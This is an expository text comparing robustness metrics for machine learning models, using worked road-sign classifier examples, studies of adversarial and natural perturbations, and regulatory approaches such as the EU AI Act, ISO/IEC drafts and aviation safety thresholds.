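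Tjhay and colleagues measure the reward lost as the total without disturbance minus the total with it:

Σ Rᵘₖ − Σ Rᵖₖ,

where k is the step. They also count the steps at which the agent's action differs from the one it takes without disturbance, and score how similar the two actions are. A score near 0 means that the actions have almost nothing in common.

| Disturbance | Reward kept | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions |
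|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance per step | over 90% | 6.1 | 0.005 |
| Random faults, 80% chance per step | over 90% | 26.6 | 0.004 |
| Alteration at every step | over 90% | 1.7 | 0.240 |
| Learned attacker | under 30% | 53.4 | 0.025 |

The number of changed actions more than quadruples from the first row to the second, and the new actions bear almost no resemblance to the old ones, yet the agent keeps over 90% of its reward in both rows. The learned attacker changes only twice as many actions as the more frequent random faults, and its changes are somewhat milder by the similarity score, but the agent loses most of its reward. This is probably due to timing, since many actions can keep a lightly loaded grid running, while one bad action at a critical moment can cause a blackout and end the run. The agent also survived for less than 30% of its usual time against the learned attacker,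 so much of the reward was lost because runs ended early.

A change in an agent's actions can matter even if its total reward hardly falls. Under random faults, the agent earned much less reward per action because it took more actions to reach a similar total. Unnecessary switching can cost money, and an operator who sees erratic recommendations may stop following them.

Reward lost is a relative indicator, with the agent's undisturbed run as its reference point. The count of changed actions is a relative threshold measure of output, because any difference counts as a failure. The similarity score is the corresponding indicator. Tjhay and colleagues leave pass marks to future work with grid operators. A 10% limit on lost reward would make that measure a relative threshold too. Agents require no new category in the scheme, but the scheme does not determine whether a tester should measure actions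 or their consequences.

### Weighted composite scores

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, measure how much a model's summary of a text changes when the text contains errors or different wording. Their composite score, for which lower is better, is

0.8 × (change in meaning) + 0.1 × |PDR| + 0.1 × (share of words edited).

The PDR here is based on word overlap with a reference summary. All three parts of the composite are relative indicators, so the composite is too. It still depends heavily on the weights, as the results for medical articles with typing errors and deleted words show. The last two columns are calculated from the published components.

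| Training method | Change in meaning | PDR (absolute value) | Words edited | Composite | Composite with the first two weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Li and colleagues give most weight to meaning because their method aims to preserve it. They argue that a drop in word overlap may partly reflect acceptable rephrasing. This is reasonable, but a buyer who trusts the reference summaries more would choose SMART.

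A composite can also mix metrics from different cells. With the earlier results for the road-sign classifiers, and regret subtracted from 100 so that higher is always better, equal weights give B the highest score:

| Component | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 76 | 73 | 71 |
| Pass fraction at 70% | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 minus largest regret | 82 | 90 | 82 |
| Share of conditions at least as good as B | 75 | 100 | 50 |
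| Average | 77 | 78.25 | 75.75 |

Equal weights don't give the components equal influence, because mean accuracy varies by only 5 points between the models while each threshold measure varies by 50. Here the two threshold measures add up to 150 for every model, so they don't affect the ranking, and B comes first because of its small regret. The equal totals depend on B receiving the maximum score in the fourth row for matching itself, and a small change in accuracy can make them unequal. If C's accuracy at night fell from 70% to 69.9%, its composite would drop by more than 6 points.

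This composite score doesn't belong in any one cell. Its relative components make it depend on the other models being compared, and its threshold components can make it jump suddenly, but a reader can't identify either effect from the total. The best way to classify it is to list the cell and weight of each component.

Weights matter more when the components don't rise and fall together, which is often the case. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, 2023) describes a weighted average of five measures: ordinary performance, robustness to shifted data, robustness to attacks, the accuracy of the model's stated confidence, and the ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Tests of more than 500 models showed very little correlation between the five. A model with a good average could therefore be poor at resisting attacks, so a buyer who needs attack resistance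 should set a separate minimum for it.

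## Why different metrics rank models differently

According to McPhail and colleagues, whether two robustness metrics agree depends on how similar their formulas are and how consistently one option beats the other. The metrics are most likely to agree when they transform, select and combine the results in similar ways and one option leads under most of the conditions they use. They are least likely to agree when their formulas differ and the lead keeps changing. If only one of these factors favours agreement, the metrics may or may not agree.

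For example, the maximax and maximin rules have almost the same formula, but maximax uses a model's best condition and maximin uses its worst. Among the invented road-sign classifiers, A's best altered result is 90% and B's is 80%, so maximax ranks A first. A's worst is 52% and B's is 66%, so maximin ranks B first. The two rules would agree if A also led at night.

### A model that is better under every condition

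McPhail and colleagues also make the stronger claim that if one option beats another under every condition, the ranking is stable "irrespective of which robustness metric is used". This is true of seven of their eleven metrics: the mean, the worst case, the best case, Hurwicz's weighted average, the two regret metrics and the domain criterion. With these metrics, a better result under one condition can never worsen a model's score if its other results stay the same. The domain criterion can produce a tie, for instance if both models pass everywhere, but it can't reverse the order.

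The claim fails for the other four metrics (mean-variance, undesirable deviations, skewness and peakedness), which reward a narrow spread or a particular shape of results. McPhail and colleagues nearly admit this elsewhere in the paper, where they warn that better results can lower a score that combines mean and variance.

Ratios can have the same problem. Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *SimLBR*, propose a reliability score for programs that detect AI-generated images:

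reliability = (mean accuracy − baseline accuracy) / standard deviation of accuracy.

The baseline is 50%, which a detector could get by guessing. The formula is adapted from the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare an investment's extra return with its risk. Suppose classifier C is updated to C2, which is better under all four altered conditions.

| | Noise | Blur | Fog | Night | Mean | Undesirable deviations (lower is better) | Reliability |
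|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 72 | 71 | 71 | 70 | 71 | 1 | 25.7 |
| C2 | 90 | 80 | 72 | 71 | 78.25 | 9 | 3.2 |

C2 loses badly on the last two metrics because it improved more under noise and blur than in fog and at night. *Safety Third* (2015) gives a similar example from finance. Adding a one-in-10,000 chance of a 25% bonus to an investment lowers its Sharpe ratio from 0.1 to 0.0995, although no investor would refuse the bonus. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) studies a remedy from financial theory, which it describes as the smallest change to the classic mean-variance rule that respects the rational ordering of investments.

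Real models provide a counterexample too. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images and on all 15 corruption types, from 57% as many for brightness to 89% as many for glass blur. ResNet-50 is therefore the better choice of the two for such images, even though its relative mean corruption error was slightly worse.

Dhakal and colleagues compared their detector of generated images, SimLBR, with an earlier one, AIDE, on images from 16 generators. AIDE was more accurate on 14 of them and had the higher mean accuracy (92.8% against 88.4%), but SimLBR had the higher reliability score (6.16 against 5.40) and the higher worst-case accuracy (75.5% against 73.3%). AIDE's reliability was lower because of its results on the other two generators, BigGAN and GauGAN. On the other 14 alone, its reliability would be about 7.8, against 6.4 for SimLBR. Choosing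 SimLBR therefore makes sense only for someone who expects future generators to resemble BigGAN and GauGAN, or who cares a great deal about the worst case.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau is a common measure of agreement between two rankings. To calculate it, one takes every possible pair of options and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, P, and the pairs that they put in opposite orders, Q. If N is the total number of pairs,

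τ = (P − Q) / N.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Mean accuracy ranks the classifiers A, B, C, while the pass fraction at 70% ranks them C, A, B. Of the three pairs of classifiers, only A and B are in the same order in both rankings, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Worst accuracy reverses the mean accuracy ranking, so tau between those two metrics is −1.

To adjust for ties, the software package rapid.robustness uses a version called tau-b, which replaces N with √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)), where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings. Ranked by largest regret, B is first and A and C are tied. Between this ranking and the one by mean accuracy, one pair is in the same order, one is in the opposite order and one is tied, so tau-b is 0.

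McPhail and colleagues instead report the share of pairs, p, that two metrics rank alike. Without ties, τ = 2p − 1, so a share of 50% corresponds to a τ of 0, the average for two unrelated rankings.

### Three planning case studies

McPhail and colleagues tested their explanation on three planning problems.

| Case | Options | Scenarios | Performance measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Adelaide, Australia | 72 plans for new water supplies, such as desalination plants and rainwater tanks | 125 | share of years in which supply meets demand |
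| Lake Como, Italy | 19 policies for releasing water from the lake | 28 | share of days without flooding; share of irrigation demand met |
| Waas, a hypothetical river modelled on the Dutch Waal | 11 flood protection plans | 3,000 | flood damage; casualties |

They compared ten metrics, which makes 45 pairs of metrics. The following table covers six of those pairs and gives the percentage of option pairs that both metrics ranked in the same order.

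| Metrics | Adelaide | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and mean-variance | 100 | 96 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Mean and largest regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Worst case and largest regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Worst case and best case | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |
| Largest regret and undesirable deviations | 63 | 97 | 6 | 87 | 89 |
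| Mean and peakedness | 9 | 45 | 24 | 40 | 47 |

The choice between absolute performance and regret made little difference to the ranking in the second row, even though one metric averages over all scenarios and the other uses only the worst. McPhail and colleagues conclude that the last step, combining the values, matters most. Peakedness, the only metric that uses kurtosis, produced rankings that differed from those of nearly every other metric. One exception to the rule is mean-variance, which combines the values differently from the mean but produced an almost identical ranking.

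The 46% agreement for Adelaide is misleading. Many of the plans there had 0% reliability in their worst scenario, so they tied under the worst-case metric. A tie under one metric and a clear order under the other doesn't count as agreement. The figure is therefore low because of these ties, not because the worst-case metric ranked different plans higher.

The Lake Como study shows that agreement between two metrics depends heavily on the results being ranked. With the same 19 policies and 28 scenarios, largest regret and undesirable deviations ranked 97% of policy pairs in the same order for flooding, but only 6% for irrigation. Without ties, 6% would correspond to a Kendall's tau of −0.88, close to a complete reversal. McPhail and colleagues attribute the disagreement to climate change, which reduces the summer water supply unevenly across the scenarios and affects some policies much more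 than others. Undesirable deviations can favour a policy that consistently delivers little water.

These percentages may not hold for other lists of options. All the plans had been selected by earlier optimisation studies, which had probably removed most of the clearly inferior ones. The measures would probably agree more often on a list with more weak options. The comparison also omits the domain criterion, the only threshold measure of the eleven, so it doesn't measure how often threshold and indicator measures agree.

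### A ranking that depends on the attack budget

In *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023) compared an undefended image classifier with three trained to resist attacks. They attacked each one on 200 small photographs from CIFAR-10, using three kinds of attack with eight settings each, and recorded the smallest successful change to each photograph. The table gives budgets in brightness levels out of 255, and lower figures are better.

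| Model | Attack success, budget of 2 | Attack success, budget of 8 | Estimated probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rice-Overfit | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Engstrom-Robust is better than Rice-Overfit at a budget of 2 and worse at a budget of 8. The two columns use the same formula and differ only in the threshold. Carmon-Semi comes first at both budgets.

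The reversal could be due to chance in which photographs were sampled. The gaps of 4 and 6 percentage points amount to 8 and 12 photographs. If each model had been tested on its own random sample, the standard errors of the gaps would be about 4 and 5 points. They are probably smaller here because all the models were tested on the same photographs, but the evidence about these two models is still weak. The much larger reversals that Risse and colleagues found between training methods are better evidence that the budget can change a ranking.

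Klemenc and Trittenbach want to avoid choosing a budget at all. They estimate the probability of damage, meaning the probability that an attack succeeds and nobody detects it. If dᵢ is the smallest successful change to image i, and Ψ(d) is the probability that a change of size d goes unnoticed, the estimate for n images is

P = (1/n) Σ Ψ(dᵢ),

where images that no attack changed successfully count as zero. Suppose that changes of size 1 always go unnoticed, and that changes of size 2, 3 and 4 do so 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Classifier E from the earlier example, which needs changes of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14, has a probability of damage of 0.72 if everyone notices the change of 14. Classifier F, which needs 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, has 0.38. F is safer by this metric, although E needs larger changes on average.

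A fixed budget is the special case in which Ψ is 1 up to the budget and 0 beyond it. If Ψ falls gradually to zero, P is the attack success rate averaged over many budgets, weighted most heavily where Ψ falls fastest. Replacing a single threshold with these weights is an improvement if somebody has measured what people notice, because the weights can then be based on those measurements.

The method assumes that detection depends on the size of a change and not on which model the attacker was trying to fool. It also assumes that the attacker uses the smallest successful change and cannot test it on the detector first, and that the damage from a successful attack is the same for every model.

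The experiment had no detector, so Klemenc and Trittenbach replaced Ψ with one minus the average attack success rate of the four models. The figures in the last column are therefore relative scores rather than real probabilities of damage. As with regret, adding a model can change every model's score. Another undefended model would put more weight on small budgets, where Engstrom-Robust does better, and could reverse its order with Rice-Overfit, since their scores differ by only 0.01.

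### Similar accuracy, different stability

Metrics can also disagree because they measure different things. Lyu, Jin and Das (2024), in *Is it the model or the metric*, tested three deepfake detectors, which classify a picture or video of a face as real or fake. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that a detector still classifies correctly. Their new metric, the robust ratio, is the share of inputs for which no change within the budget shifts the detector's output probability by more than a tolerance b.

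The robust ratio can be stricter or more lenient than a metric that counts correct answers under attack. If an attack lowers a model's estimated probability that a fake picture is fake from 0.95 to 0.70, the answer is still right, but the input fails the robust ratio at a tolerance of 0.2. If the probability falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the answer becomes wrong, but the input passes at a tolerance of 0.05.

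Lyu and colleagues used 7,680 images, a small set of two-second videos, three kinds of attack and tolerances from 0 to 0.2. For a given attack, the three detectors had similar robust accuracy, but their robust ratios differed and depended heavily on the tolerance. The short study presents its results as graphs without error bars, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the differences are. The attacks may also have missed some harmful changes, which would make the measured ratios too high. Even a real difference in robust ratio would not show which detector is more often right.

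Hendrycks and Dietterich found a clearer case in which accuracy improved while stability worsened. Besides ImageNet-C, they made short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, and measured how much a classifier's answers changed. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network, lowered the mean corruption error of the VGG-19 classifier from 88.9 to 81.6 but made its answers less stable on the sequences.

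### Variation between training runs

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small network to recognize handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. Within each group, the copies differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights. They stopped training each copy when it reached a set accuracy, then used a verification program to try to prove, for 100 images per copy, that no change to the image within a set size limit could alter the copy's answer.

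The digit networks had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But at one budget, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between copies. The largest standard deviation for the Mars networks was 11.8 points. Le and Cao compared the 28.9 and 11.8 point figures with the largest gains in 11 papers on improving certified robustness, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals. Both figures exceed all 11 gains, though the difference between the Mars figure and the largest gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

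This is a good reason to distrust small gains from single training runs, but it doesn't show that the 11 results were wrong. Le and Cao used ordinary training, and networks trained with methods designed to make proofs easier may vary less. They also tested very small budgets, chosen to cover the range where the share of proofs falls from high to low. For the digits, raising the budget from 0.006 to 0.008 cut the average share from 82% to 22%. When the share falls this steeply, a slight difference in how large a change each copy can withstand becomes a large difference in the share that passes.

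The number of runs also affects how reliable a comparison is. With a standard deviation of 11.8 points between runs, the difference between two equally good methods would have a standard deviation of about 17 points with one run each, and about 5 points if each method's score were averaged over ten runs. A gain of 9 points over ten runs would therefore be suggestive but not conclusive.

Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether copies that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 at every budget for digits, but ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 for Mars. This suggests that the high-scoring digit networks were more robust, at least on similar images, while some of the high-scoring Mars networks may have done well only because of which images were chosen. Le and Cao argue that picking the best seed after testing is unsound. This is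 right for a researcher who wants to show that a training method works, but a buyer gets one finished network and can reasonably choose the copy with the best score if it also does well on fresh images.

### What to conclude from a disagreement

More data reduces noise but doesn't remove a real disagreement between metrics. Suppose the night results for the road-sign classifiers come from 1,000 images. The 18-point gap between A and C is then more than eight times its standard error, so A's weakness at night is real, and further testing would not make mean accuracy and worst-case accuracy agree about these two models. But C's score of 70% is exactly the pass threshold and has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If its true accuracy is exactly 70%, C would fail about half of such tests, so its perfect pass fraction is partly luck.

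To check whether two metrics really rank models differently, researchers can split the test images in half at random, rank the models on each half with the same metric, and calculate tau between the two rankings. If tau between the rankings from the two different metrics is about as high, there is little evidence of a real difference. For claims about training methods, researchers should repeat the check with different seeds.

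If the disagreement is real, a buyer can next check whether one model performs better under every condition. If one does, a metric that ranks the other model higher is measuring something other than performance, and a buyer who cares about performance can ignore it. If metrics such as the mean and the worst case disagree, neither model is better under every condition, so the buyer has to look at where each one fails and decide which failures matter more.

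A single metric is best when the requirement is clear before the test. If a town needs at least 70% accuracy in every condition, the pass fraction shows whether a model meets that requirement, and publishing five other scores would mainly help sellers find one that makes their product look good. For a public benchmark, whose users have different needs, it is better to publish the results for each condition and several metrics that can rank models differently. The mean, mean-variance and largest regret ranked at least 89% of pairs alike in all the planning cases, so winning on all three is not much stronger evidence than winning on one.

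Reporting how far a model misses a requirement can also help. A function in rapid.robustness returns zero for a pass and the size of the shortfall for a failure. With a pass mark of 70%, B fails in two conditions by a total of 6 points, while A fails in one by 18. A has the higher pass fraction, but a town that could tolerate a narrow miss would have good reason to prefer B.

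## Whether regulation needs absolute measures

A town that wants a road-sign classifier picks one from those on sale. A regulator has a different task. It has to decide whether anyone may use a particular classifier at all, and it may have only one application on its desk. This leads to a simple argument that regulation needs absolute measures:

1. A regulator must decide whether people may use one particular system.
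2. It should allow the system only if the system is safe enough for its purpose.
3. A system can be better than all its rivals and still not be safe enough.
4. The regulator therefore needs to know how well the system itself performs, so the measure must be absolute.
5. A yes or no decision needs a line between the two answers, so the measure must also have a threshold.

A model can have low regret and still be too inaccurate to approve, because regret only compares it with its rivals. Suppose every accuracy in the invented table were 40 points lower. At night A would read 12% of signs, B 26% and C 30%, and no sensible regulator would approve any of them. Yet every regret would stay the same, because the best result in each column would also fall by 40 points. B would still rank first, with a largest regret of 10 points.

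The fourth step is slightly too strong, however. A regulator who knows that B's regret in fog is 6 points, and that the best model gets 74%, can work out that B gets 68%. The regulator needs the level of performance, and can get it from a relative measure if the developer also supplies the reference value.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a good test of the argument because it makes robustness a legal requirement. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as software that decides university admissions or assesses creditworthiness. Cars and aircraft mostly have their own approval laws, so the road-sign classifiers are only an illustration here. Under paragraph 1, the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of such systems must reach "an appropriate level", and their performance on all three must be consistent over the whole lifecycle. Paragraph 4 requires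 them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient against people who try to exploit their weaknesses.

The article gives no figure for any of this. Tamponi and colleagues criticise it for setting general objectives without metrics or acceptability thresholds. Under paragraph 2, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. But once these obligations apply, a provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name) could be fined for breaching them. Owotogbe and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

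Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act also doesn't define "consistent" performance or "lifecycle", or explain what part accuracy should play in measuring robustness. The sellers of A and C could therefore each find support in paragraph 1 for a different metric. If consistency means that accuracy falls little when conditions change, C is the best of the three classifiers, because it never loses more than 6 points. If an appropriate level means high average accuracy under the altered conditions, A is the best, and C misreads 29% of signs.

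Nolte and colleagues also point out that paragraph 4 deals with unintentional causes of failure and paragraph 5 with intentional ones. In research terms, natural robustness belongs under paragraph 4 and adversarial robustness under paragraph 5. A single score that averages results in fog with results under attack would mix evidence about two separate obligations, and a provider could meet one and fail the other without this being visible in the score.

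Another difficulty is that the obligations apply to whole systems, while most researchers measure models. Paragraph 4 allows providers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. Suppose A's manufacturer adds a light sensor that returns sign reading to the driver for 90% of night images. If A misreads the other 10% at its usual rate of 48%, the car acts on a wrong reading for only 4.8% of night images. The model's accuracy at night is still 52%, so a metric calculated from the model alone would show neither this improvement nor the drawback that the driver has to read most of the signs.

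Other parts of the Act support the argument more directly. Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that users can expect. But the Act lets the provider choose the thresholds, and for most high-risk systems outside biometrics the provider also carries out the assessment. Public authorities usually become involved later, if they inspect a system already on the market. The argument's first premise, that a regulator decides on each system, therefore describes this arrangement poorly.

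### The missing European standard

EU product law normally leaves technical details to standards. A standard that the Commission accepts becomes a harmonised standard, and the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write such standards for the AI Act, including one on robustness, by 30 April 2025. The two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they announced an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

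Standards work on robustness has fallen behind work on several other topics. In December 2025, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, still expected the draft prEN 18229-2 to become the main standard on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the same draft as a standard on transparency. Robustness has apparently moved to a new Part 5 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The German standards body's project listing gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both Part 5 and a separate part on accuracy, and it lists no draft for Part 5. The cybersecurity standard is further along. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) went to national members for comment in May 2026, so providers may get guidance on attacks before they get any on natural disturbances such as fog.

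The EU has meanwhile postponed the obligations themselves, to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The first deadline is about 16 months after the start of work on Part 5, which is tight but perhaps not hopeless. The standard on quality management was about to go out for comment in October 2025, and Portail Qualité listed it as published in July 2026. But that standard already had a complete draft in October 2025.

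Even a finished standard might not contain a pass mark. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one general standard could be specific enough, because the acceptable loss of performance depends on where people use the system. They propose a general standard for principles and terminology, more specific standards for particular fields, and a shared repository to which providers could add new tests. Specialists in medical imaging could then set limits for scanners without also setting them for software that sorts job applications.

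### Pass marks in ISO/IEC 24029-3

The draft international standard on statistical methods, ISO/IEC 24029-3, gives some idea of what a robustness standard might require. Voting on the draft closed in April 2026, and ISO/IEC still lists it as under development. It would require testers to set a threshold before the test and justify it in writing (ISO/IEC, 2025). They would also have to test each part of the system's intended domain against its own threshold and repeat the tests regularly on data from actual use. The draft gives no figures for the thresholds, on the grounds that they depend on the task and context.

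One of its rules is a relative threshold measure, which does not fit the argument for absolute measures. A system passes if its performance drops by less than the threshold when conditions change from expected to unexpected. A loses 20 points of accuracy between clean images and the average of the four altered conditions, B loses 17 and C loses 5. With a threshold of 10 points, only C passes, although it has the lowest average accuracy. Evaluators would therefore need a separate requirement for accuracy.

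The draft also has a loophole. If nobody sets a threshold at the start of a project, the developer must set one later, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A developer who already knew that B loses about 17 points could still set a limit of 20 before the formal test, and B would pass. The main protection for users is then the written justification, which works only if somebody with the power to reject it reads it.

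### Spain's guideline

While providers wait for the European standards, AESIA has published a non-binding guideline on robustness. It recommends that providers set minimum acceptable values for their robustness metrics and guarantee them in the system's documentation. If a system cannot meet these values, the provider should make it possible to alert a human operator or shut the system down. This is close to the argument's conclusion, except that providers choose the minimum values for their own systems.

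The guideline describes testing as a loop. A provider sets goals and metrics, plans and runs experiments, and analyses the results. If robustness is insufficient, the provider returns to whichever stage can correct the problem. It may then improve the system, but it may also add metrics, rethink the experiments or change how it collects data. This is reasonable during development, but in a final assessment it would let a provider keep changing the test until the system passed. The provider can also weaken a guarantee it finds impossible to keep if it updates the documentation and notifies the organisations using the system.

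One of AESIA's examples is a system that detects false reports to the police. The testers take reports labelled true or false, randomly change 5% of the words, and study how sensitive the system is to the changes. The example sets no limit on how many classifications may change. AESIA considers it especially serious to dismiss a genuine report, but the test wouldn't reveal this mistake if the system made it both before and after the changes.

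### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulation uses a strict absolute threshold. In its guidance on large aeroplanes (AMC 25.1309), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts a failure that would cause a catastrophe only if its average probability is no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A manufacturer can't meet this requirement by showing that its aeroplanes are safer than its rivals'.

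Yet the figure began as a comparison. According to the same guidance, serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about 10% of them, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to be no worse than this. They made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which gives a limit of one per billion flight hours for each. An absolute threshold can therefore come from a relative judgement about what people already tolerate, and manufacturers can then use it without looking at any other aeroplane.

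Testing alone can't show that a system meets such a low limit. If a system fails at a constant rate of one in a billion per hour, the chance of no failures in t hours is e^(−t/10⁹). This chance falls to 5% after about 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead combine evidence about individual parts. For example, two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This is harder with machine learning, because two image classifiers processing images of the same foggy scene are unlikely to fail independently.

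EASA therefore commissioned a research project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval). Its final report (2024) reviews methods for showing that training data are representative, that a model will work on new data and that it is robust. It does not set a single accuracy figure that every model must reach. An aviation authority still has to work out what the failure limit for the whole aircraft implies for one classifier, which depends on what else in the aircraft would catch the classifier's mistakes.

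### What auditors want from acceptance criteria

Owotogbe and colleagues collected requirements for auditing robustness claims from 74 papers and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. Under these requirements, auditors should state their acceptance criteria and settle them while planning the tests, with help from experts in the relevant field.

About 83% of the practitioners agreed that audits should use standardised metrics, and about 86% agreed that audits should adapt to the field in which people use the system. The 11% who disagreed with standardised metrics were the highest level of disagreement with any of the 43 requirements. Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that standards bodies should set common requirements for supporting a robustness claim, without imposing "a single test, metric, or threshold" on everyone. Auditors could still apply the same pass mark to similar systems with similar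 uses.

The survey is rather weak evidence about what experienced auditors think. About 81% of respondents had at most three years of experience in assessing robustness, and only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. Most were aged 18 to 24. As Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge, agreement that a requirement sounds sensible also doesn't show that it leads to better audits. But their recommendation matches the AI Act and the ISO/IEC draft, which both require thresholds and leave the numbers to be chosen for each use.

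### Laws that compare

Some safety laws compare one product with another, so regulation does not always need absolute measures. In the United States, a manufacturer can get clearance for many medical devices by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale (the predicate). The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology is different, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Most AI-enabled medical devices on the US market have come through this route, called 510(k) after a section of the law.

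This apparent counterexample resembles a non-inferiority test, and the comparison can justify clearance only if the predicate is itself acceptable. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described the process as focused on "equivalence, not safety". Some early predicates were on sale before the device law of 1976 and had never gone through a full review. A manufacturer may also have several predicates to choose from. Suppose road-sign classifiers followed this route with a margin of 2 points. A new model that read 64% of signs at night would fail against C, which reads 70%, but pass against B, which reads 66%. For a novel device with no predicate, the manufacturer must provide evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. The comparative route saves work where somebody has already made an absolute judgement, but its reliability depends on that judgement.

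The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Unlike regret, this standard doesn't change when a rival company releases a better car. It also allows for the difficulty of each condition, because people find fog hard too. If researchers measured how many signs such drivers read in fog and at night, the regulator could publish the results as minimum accuracies, and a developer could test against them without access to any other vehicle.

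The reference point is hard to measure. Accident statistics cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a vehicle that matched the average would fall short of the standard. Somebody has to decide which drivers count as careful and competent, and that decision can matter as much as the pass mark. The standard is worded as a comparison, but regulators would have to turn it into something like an absolute threshold to use it in a test.

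There is more reason to use comparison when refusing a system would leave people with something worse. Suppose drivers on their own notice 60% of signs at night, the regulator requires 75%, and the best classifier available to the town is B, which reads 66%. Refusing B would leave more signs unread, provided drivers would pay as much attention with B as without it. Whether a system is safe enough therefore depends partly on what people would do without it. The UK law reflects this, since its safety principles must also aim to make roads safer than they would otherwise be. The regulator would still need to know that B reads 66% of signs, not just that it beats some other classifier. It would also need to check whether drivers stop looking for signs once a machine reads them.

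### A standard that moves with the technology

The AI Act itself involves a comparison, since Article 8 requires providers to take account of "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The phrase "as resilient as possible" in Article 15 also seems to depend on what developers can achieve. An unchanged system could therefore fall below the required level when better systems appear. AESIA similarly recommends that organisations using a system have statistics that compare it with state-of-the-art models.

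This is compatible with an absolute minimum. A regulator could require a model to reach a fixed level and also to be reasonably close to the state of the art:

f(x, s) ≥ max(τ, r(s) − δ),

where τ is the fixed minimum, r(s) is the state-of-the-art performance under condition s, and δ is the largest acceptable gap. Suppose τ is 70%, δ is 15 points, and the best result of the three classifiers represents the state of the art.

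| Condition | Best result | Required | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 90 | 75 | pass | pass | fail |
| Blur | 88 | 73 | pass | pass | fail |
| Fog | 74 | 70 | pass | fail | pass |
| Night | 70 | 70 | fail | fail | pass |

With the fixed minimum alone, C would pass in every condition. With the comparison added, it fails under noise and blur, because A's results show that much better performance is possible there. In fog and at night, the fixed minimum stops the regulator from accepting a poor result merely because no model has done better. If every model became 40 points worse, the score needed to pass the comparison would be much lower, but the minimum would still be 70% and all three models would fail.

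Under this rule, developers can't know in advance what they will have to achieve. If the fourth classifier, D, came on sale with 99% accuracy under noise, the noise requirement would rise to 84% and B would fail. A regulator could make the requirements more predictable by updating r(s) only every few years and by ignoring systems that achieve one excellent result at the expense of everything else. The words "generally acknowledged" in Article 8 seem to allow for this, since one company's new product doesn't immediately become accepted practice.

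### Conditions nobody tested

The value of an absolute pass mark depends on which conditions are tested. If the test leaves out the night images, A reads at least 74% of signs in every condition and meets a minimum of 70%. The regulator could then approve A without learning that it misreads almost half the signs after dark. A figure such as "at least 74%" may also reassure people more than a ranking would, because it sounds like a fact about the classifier rather than the test.

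This is a serious objection to relying on the pass mark, but it applies to comparison with rivals too. If the night images are left out, A is the best model in every remaining condition, so its largest regret falls to zero.

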